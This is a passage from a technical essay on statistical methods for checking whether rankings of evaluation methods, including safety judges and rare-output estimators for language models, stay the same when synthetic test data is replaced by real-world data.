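| AIDE | 90.8 | 67.0 | 78.9 | 67.0 | 23.8 |
| SAFE | 88.4 | 58.6 | 73.5 | 58.6 | 29.8 |
| UnivFD | 77.2 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 6.0 |

AIDE has a higher mean than UnivFD but a lower worst result. If these were the only two conditions, AIDE would be more accurate until images with new subjects made up about three quarters of the total. A newsroom that can't predict which images it will receive might still prefer UnivFD.

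If a test has many small conditions, the lowest measured accuracy will usually be below the true accuracy for that condition, because the lowest score is likely to be one that chance has pushed down. It therefore needs an error estimate like any other figure.

### How often noise reverses a ranking

Suppose method A is truly better than method B by the same amount on synthetic and real data, and this difference equals one standard error in each test. A then has an 84% chance of scoring higher in each test. The chance that the two tests have different winners is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%, even though the distribution has no effect. If the true difference is two standard errors, the chance falls to about 4%. With ten equally good methods, two independent tests will have different winners 90% of the time.

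*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) ranked translation systems with three metrics and compared each ranking with one based on human ratings. For German–English, Kendall's τ was 0.683 for BLEU, 0.667 for chrF and 0.650 for BERTScore. For Chinese–English, it was 0.733, 0.752 and 0.771, which reversed the order of the metrics. But the metrics differed by only one or two pairs of systems. The 16 German–English systems form 120 pairs, of which the metrics put 101, 100 and 99 in the same order as the human ratings. For Chinese–English, the counts were 91, 92 and 93 out of 105. When Lu and colleagues combined the three metrics into one score, its 95% interval for German–English ran from 0.617 to 0.717, which is much wider than the gaps between the metrics.

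Testing the methods on the same cases reduces the noise in the comparison. Suppose the two essay graders' errors both have a standard deviation of 5 marks and a correlation of 0.8, because an essay that is hard for one grader is usually hard for the other. If both grade the same 100 essays, the difference between their average errors has a standard error of 0.32 marks. If each grades a separate set of 100, the standard error is 0.71 marks, and each would need to grade 500 essays to reduce it to 0.32.

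### Measuring the interaction with a paired bootstrap

Let D(d) be A's average error minus B's on distribution d. The effect of the change of distribution is

I = D(real) − D(test)

Subtracting removes the method effects from the error decomposition, so I contains only interaction terms. A *paired bootstrap* estimates how much I would vary if the evaluator had drawn different cases:

1. Score every method on every case, and keep the scores for each case together in one row.
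2. Draw as many rows from the test data as there are cases in it, at random and with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. Do the same with the real data.
3. On the new samples, calculate each method's average error, D(test), D(real) and I, and note which method wins under each condition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each quantity as its 95% interval.

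If the interval for I excludes zero, the change of distribution affected the two methods differently. This doesn't show a reversal, since A might lead on both distributions. Good evidence of a reversal requires the intervals for D(test) and D(real) to lie entirely on opposite sides of zero. An evaluator who checks many pairs of methods should also correct for the number of checks, because some pairs will pass by chance.

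Resampling should draw units that are independent of each other. If ten questions come from the same document, it should draw whole documents. When the real cases are edited versions of the test cases, each draw should include both versions. If a metric's quality is measured by a correlation, the correlation has to be recalculated on each new sample.

Drawing new cases doesn't account for other sources of random variation, such as differences between training runs. In one of Lu and colleagues' comparisons, the standard deviation between training runs was 5.1 times the half-width of the bootstrap interval, which was calculated with the runs held fixed. They estimate that the comparison needed at least eight runs to establish the direction of the difference.

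They also found that an implementation mistake can hide uncertainty. Their first interval for a combination of three AI judges ran from 0.70 to 0.70 because the program resampled the translations after averaging each system's scores, when resampling could no longer change anything. The corrected interval was 0.683 to 0.750, and the number of system pairs whose order was uncertain rose from zero to nine.

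### The loss from choosing the synthetic winner

Someone who has to choose one method needs to know how much worse off they will be if they trust the synthetic test. Let s be the method with the lowest error on the synthetic data. The loss from choosing it is

loss = E(s, real) − min over m of E(m, real)

This is zero if the same method wins under both conditions, even if the other methods change rank. It has the same units as the error, so one can compare it with the cost of collecting real data.

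A higher rank correlation does not always mean a smaller loss from choosing the top-ranked method. In the comparison of twelve methods for estimating accuracy without labels, class transport distance ranked first on both artificial datasets. The rankings under artificial and natural shift agreed more closely for ImageNet, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60, than for CIFAR-10, with 0.38, but the loss from choosing class transport distance was larger for ImageNet. On natural ImageNet data, its correlation with true accuracy was 0.79, against 0.97 for the best method, a loss of 0.18. On natural CIFAR-10 data, it was 0.89 against 0.98, a loss of 0.09. The three translation metrics are an extreme case. Their German–English and Chinese–English rankings have a correlation of −1, but someone who chose BLEU from the German–English results would misorder only two more of the 105 Chinese–English pairs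 than someone who chose BERTScore.

Putting measured errors into the formula tends to overstate the loss, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually below that method's true error. With ten equally good methods and independent noise, the measured loss averages about 1.5 standard errors, although the true loss is zero. To avoid this, an evaluator can split the real cases in half, choose the method with the lowest error on one half, and measure its lead over the synthetic winner on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the cases.

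### An illustration: from independent tokens to real prompts

Nobody has tested whether MHIS, ITGIS and QLD rank the same on natural text as they do on independently drawn tokens. The test design below is an illustration, and all its results are invented.

The test uses Wu and Hilton's four-layer model and their distribution of English words. It keeps the length of the strings at 26 tokens, the budget at 65,536 model calls and the loss the same throughout. The target tokens are those with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ under each distribution. They won't always be the same tokens, since a word that is a rare output for random strings may be a common one for prose, but the mix of rarer and less rare targets should match. Only the source of the input changes:

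| Input | What is new | Can MHIS and ITGIS run? | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | – | Yes | 2³² samples |
| Word pairs | Each token depends on the one before | Yes, with changes | 2³² samples at little extra cost |
| Generated text | Each token depends on all earlier ones | Yes, with more computation | Depends on the generator's speed |
| Real prompts | People wrote the text | No | Limited by the number of prompts |

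*Word pairs.* The evaluator counts which tokens follow which in a large collection of English text. Simple counting isn't enough, because, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) explains, it gives a probability of zero to every pair that happens not to occur in the collection. With the model's vocabulary of 48,262 tokens there are about 2.3 billion possible pairs, so most would be missing, and MHIS's random walk could never pass through them. One solution is to mix the pair counts with the overall token frequencies:

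Pr(next | previous) = λ × pair frequency + (1 − λ) × token frequency

At λ = 0 the tokens are independent, and raising λ strengthens the dependence between neighbours while leaving each token's overall frequency almost unchanged. When MHIS replaces a token, it must now compare the probabilities of two pairs. ITGIS can still choose each position separately if it calculates its weights from the pair probabilities. Running the modified methods at λ = 0 checks that the modifications haven't changed their results. If the ranking then changes as λ rises, dependence between neighbours is enough to cause the change.

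In the generated-text condition, a small language model trained on real prompts writes the strings. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to calculate the probability of such text. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given all the earlier tokens. If a three-token string has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, its probability is 0.001. MHIS requires this probability for every candidate string. Comparing this condition with the word pairs shows whether grammar and subject matter affect the ranking beyond the effect of neighbouring words.

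To compute the reference answer, the evaluator now needs 2³² strings of 26 tokens, or about 112 billion tokens. A generator that writes a million tokens per second would finish in 31 hours, but one that writes 10,000 per second would take more than four months. Measuring a probability p to within about 10% takes 100/p samples, so the easiest way to reduce the sampling is to drop the rarest targets. The evaluator then has to drop them from the earlier conditions too, because the ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD depended on how rare the targets were.

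*Real prompts.* The number of available prompts limits what can be measured, even with an unlimited computing budget. In a collection of a million prompts, an output with probability 10⁻⁷ will probably never occur, and measuring its probability to within 10% would take a billion. A million prompts give that precision only for probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ or higher. The test could use outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and give each method only 1,000 model calls, so that the outputs are still rare relative to the budget. All the earlier conditions would need a second run with these settings. The results would still not show which method is best at 10⁻⁹.

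MHIS and ITGIS also can't run on real prompts, because the exact probabilities of those prompts are unknown. Generated text is therefore the most realistic input on which MHIS and QLD can be compared. QLD and Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS can run on both generated text and real prompts. If each method's errors are similar on the two, generated text is a more believable substitute for real prompts when testing MHIS as well.

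Fixing the prompt and sampling many replies avoids the need for the missing probabilities, but it measures the risk for only that prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does this to isolate the problem of finding rare replies, and acknowledges that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs.

Suppose the first three conditions gave these results, where a negative difference means that MHIS is better:

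| Input | MHIS | QLD | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 1.20 | 1.45 | −0.25 | −0.37 to −0.13 |
| Word pairs | 1.30 | 1.45 | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.01 |
| Generated text | 1.75 | 1.55 | +0.20 | +0.04 to +0.36 |

MHIS wins on independent tokens and QLD wins on generated text. Both intervals exclude zero, so this would be good evidence of a reversal. The difference between the two methods changed by 0.10 from independent tokens to word pairs, with an interval of about −0.08 to 0.28, which could be noise. It changed by 0.35 from word pairs to generated text, with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.56. So structure beyond neighbouring words is the main thing that hurts MHIS. Choosing MHIS based on the independent tokens would lose 0.20.

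### Measuring realism directly

A simpler approach would be to measure how realistic the test data are and trust the ranking if they score well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, propose such a measure based on question difficulty. They use the results of a range of models to estimate each question's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, then calculate the *Wasserstein distance*, W, between the benchmark's difficulties and those of the target. For two sets of equal size, one sorts both by difficulty, pairs them off in order and averages the gaps. For example, if the test essays have difficulties 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the real essays have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, W is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2.

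Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much the distance can distort a comparison of two models. If the gap between the models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the target| ≤ L × W

The proof requires only that the gap depend on difficulty, so it also applies to two evaluation methods. If the gap between the essay graders changes steadily by six marks from the easiest essays to the hardest, and the distance is 0.1, the average gap can shift by at most 0.6 marks. A lead of more than 0.6 marks on the test essays therefore can't reverse. Finding L requires some idea of how the methods do on the hardest real cases, which the evaluator often doesn't know.

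Sun and colleagues measured how far 25 benchmarks were from a uniform spread of difficulties, and ten had a distance of at least 0.10. They used a uniform spread because they had no particular target in mind. They show that this is the neutral choice when nothing is known about the target, but don't claim that it is realistic. If most real questions are easy, a benchmark that matches its real use perfectly could have a large distance.

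They also measure the widest range of difficulty that contains no questions. A model can improve within this gap without its benchmark score changing, however often the test is repeated. This is a form of narrow coverage, and having more questions doesn't always prevent it. HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, has a wider gap (0.165) than two of the three 30-question AIME mathematics sets.

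However, the formula holds only if the gap between the graders depends only on difficulty. Essays made of shuffled paragraphs could be exactly as hard to grade as real ones and still contain no argument. The distance would then be zero, and the formula would imply the same average gap on both sets, even though the missing structure probably affects the gap too.

A broader approach is to have a language model judge which cases look real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks a test transcript as more realistic than one from real use. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Menon tested this measure on ten transcripts generated with the auditing tool Petri and ten real conversations. The result depended heavily on the order of the two transcripts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the test transcripts' win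 rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 7 to 9 points higher.

Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but the judges still disagreed. The balanced win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet and 4% to 7% with Opus. When the judges rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, every real transcript had a higher average than every test transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. Averaging three ratings per transcript may explain part of that difference, because it removes some of the noise that affects a single comparison. Menon recommends balancing the order and using the win rate only alongside other measures. The sample is small, and both judges come from one company.

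Even an ideal realism win rate of 50% wouldn't show that a ranking of methods will hold under realistic conditions. The judge compares only one transcript from each source at a time, so it can't detect that all the test transcripts are of one kind. Realism measures are most useful for finding faults in test data before anyone runs the methods.

### Known-answer tests

Another check is to build cases whose correct order is known in advance and see which methods reproduce it. Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) did this in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*. They tested metrics that predict how useful a set of synthetic images will be for training an object detector, a program that finds and labels things in pictures. The metrics compare the synthetic images with real ones, which is quicker than training a detector on each set.

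Nam and colleagues built 20 sets of aerial images and scored them with 16 existing metrics. Three groups of these sets had a known order from best to worst. The best sets came from the same footage as the real images and had the same mix of objects. The next best had a balanced mix of objects but came from other footage. The worst came from the same footage as the real images but were limited to a single class, scene or range of object sizes.

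They also tested the metrics against detectors trained on other synthetic sets, for COCO (everyday photographs) and VisDrone (drone images). The table gives the average rank that three metrics assigned to each group, where 1 means closest to the real images. It also gives the metrics' Spearman correlations with the trained detectors' accuracy.

| Metric | Same footage, balanced | Other footage, balanced | Same footage, narrow | COCO | VisDrone |
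|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 2.75 | 12.50 | 6.50 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| MMD (CLIP) | 5.50 | 5.25 | 13.25 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein (DINO) | 5.00 | 5.25 | 13.25 | 0.76 | −0.38 |

FID, which uses the Fréchet distance, gives better scores to familiar footage even when the mix of objects is wrong. MMD, which compares images pair by pair, detects the wrong mix but barely distinguishes the footage. Of the 16, only Gromov–Wasserstein, which compares the pattern of distances within each set, got the order right, and only by a quarter of a rank. Yet on VisDrone it tended to rank the more useful training sets lower, while FID, which failed the known-answer test, did well on both datasets.

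The two tests measure different abilities. In the comparison with trained detectors, all the synthetic sets had nearly the same mix of objects and differed only in appearance, so a metric's ability to detect a wrong mix didn't help. A known-answer test can reveal a particular weakness, but passing one doesn't make a metric the best choice when datasets differ in other ways.

The results with trained detectors also show how much the best metric depends on the dataset. The rankings of the 16 existing metrics on COCO and VisDrone have a Spearman correlation of −0.18. The best metric on COCO, a sliced Wasserstein distance, has a correlation of 0.95 with detector accuracy there but only 0.68 on VisDrone, where the best metric reaches 0.95. FID ranks fifth on both datasets, and its correlation is within 0.06 of the best metric's on each.

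Nam and colleagues' own method, which compares images within groups that contain similar objects, has the highest correlation on each dataset, 0.98 and 0.96. But these figures come from two different versions, and the one that did best on VisDrone reached only 0.53 on COCO. A user with no trained detectors to compare wouldn't know which version to choose, so tuning has to include that choice.

Cases with known answers can also help when a reference value is impractical to compute. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. Importance sampling would fail because it couldn't find an input that produces a chosen code. But the probability of each code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This case would expose methods that depend on finding such inputs, though it wouldn't show how often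 language models behave like hash functions.

### A registered audit of moving rankings

A ranking can change when the evaluator changes the scoring, even if the cases and outputs stay the same. Lu and colleagues studied this mainly for rankings of AI systems. They kept the systems' outputs fixed and changed one setting at a time, such as the scoring function, the version of the correct answers or the threshold at which a prediction counts. Most of the systems extract relations from documents, such as the fact that a person works for a company.

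In 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems, the order reversed 13 times. Ten of the reversals came from replacing each system's own threshold with a fixed value of 0.5, three from using a corrected set of answers, and none from changing the scoring function. The 13 reversals aren't independent, because the same systems and the same change of threshold recur.

If A leads B by more than the combined amount their scores move when the scoring changes, their order can't reverse. For example, if A leads by 6 points and the scores move by 2 and 3 points, B can gain at most 5 on A. The same reasoning applies to evaluation methods when the test distribution changes instead, but both movements have to be measured, so the rule can't replace a test on the new distribution.

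Lu and colleagues also propose averaging the results from several reasonable settings and declaring a tie when the interval for the difference includes zero. For the German–English and Chinese–English translation systems, this rule declared ties for all 14 pairs whose order depended on the metric. It caught 73% of the reversals on translation data from another year, but only 3 of 13 on relation extraction. However, at least one individual metric had found a clear difference in 66% of the tied German–English pairs and 88% of the tied Chinese–English pairs.

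Registering a plan before seeing the results makes it harder to choose the analysis that gives the most interesting answer. Lu and colleagues reported predictions that failed. They expected the direction of one difference to agree in fewer than 80% of 15 training runs, but it agreed in 13 (87%). They also predicted a correlation of at least 0.7 between two measures of instability and found −0.96, though they consider that test uninformative because it used only six points from two tasks. Their registration offers limited protection because some of the data existed before they fixed the plan on 3 October 2026, and they logged 147 amendments. They also describe the count of 13 reversals as exploratory.

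### When realistic labels are scarce

Labeling data from real use is often the most expensive part of the procedure, but comparing two methods takes fewer labels than measuring each method's accuracy. Comparing two safety judges, for example, requires labels only for the replies on which they disagree. When they give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the reply doesn't affect the difference between their accuracies.

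Suppose the judges disagree on 8% of 5,000 real replies and are about equally accurate. Labelling 100 random replies gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. Labelling 100 of the disagreements reduces it to 0.8 points, which would take about 1,250 random labels. The labeller shouldn't know which judge gave which verdict. Labels on the disagreements alone can't measure either judge's overall accuracy, for the same reason that labels on replies flagged by StrongREJECT couldn't.

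Another way to save labels is to test only the methods that did best on synthetic data. This is reasonable when the synthetic test identifies a good group of methods, even if it doesn't rank them correctly, as damaged text did for translation metrics. It would have failed for summarization, where the best metrics weren't in the top five on damaged text. Including a simple baseline and one method that works differently from the finalists takes little extra work and provides some protection against this failure.

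A small real sample also can't reliably show which kinds of case never occur. If a kind is absent from n randomly chosen cases, it could still make up as much as about 3/n of all cases, with 95% confidence. Attacks in computer code needed a share of only about 2% to reverse the order of two prompt-injection detectors, so ruling out that share would take about 150 real inputs with no code in any of them. These inputs don't need labels, which usually makes them much cheaper to collect.

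Automatic labels can sometimes describe the real data well enough. Nam and colleagues' method requires information about which objects the real images contain. When they replaced human labels with those of two existing detectors, the correlation between the method's scores and the trained detectors' accuracy fell only from 0.98 to 0.94 with one and 0.97 with the other. The existing detectors made mistakes on individual objects but got the overall mix nearly right, which was all the method required. Automatic labels are riskier as the reference answer, because a method that shares the labelling model's mistakes will look more accurate than it is. For that purpose, a few hundred human labels on cases where the methods disagree are more useful than thousands of automatic ones.
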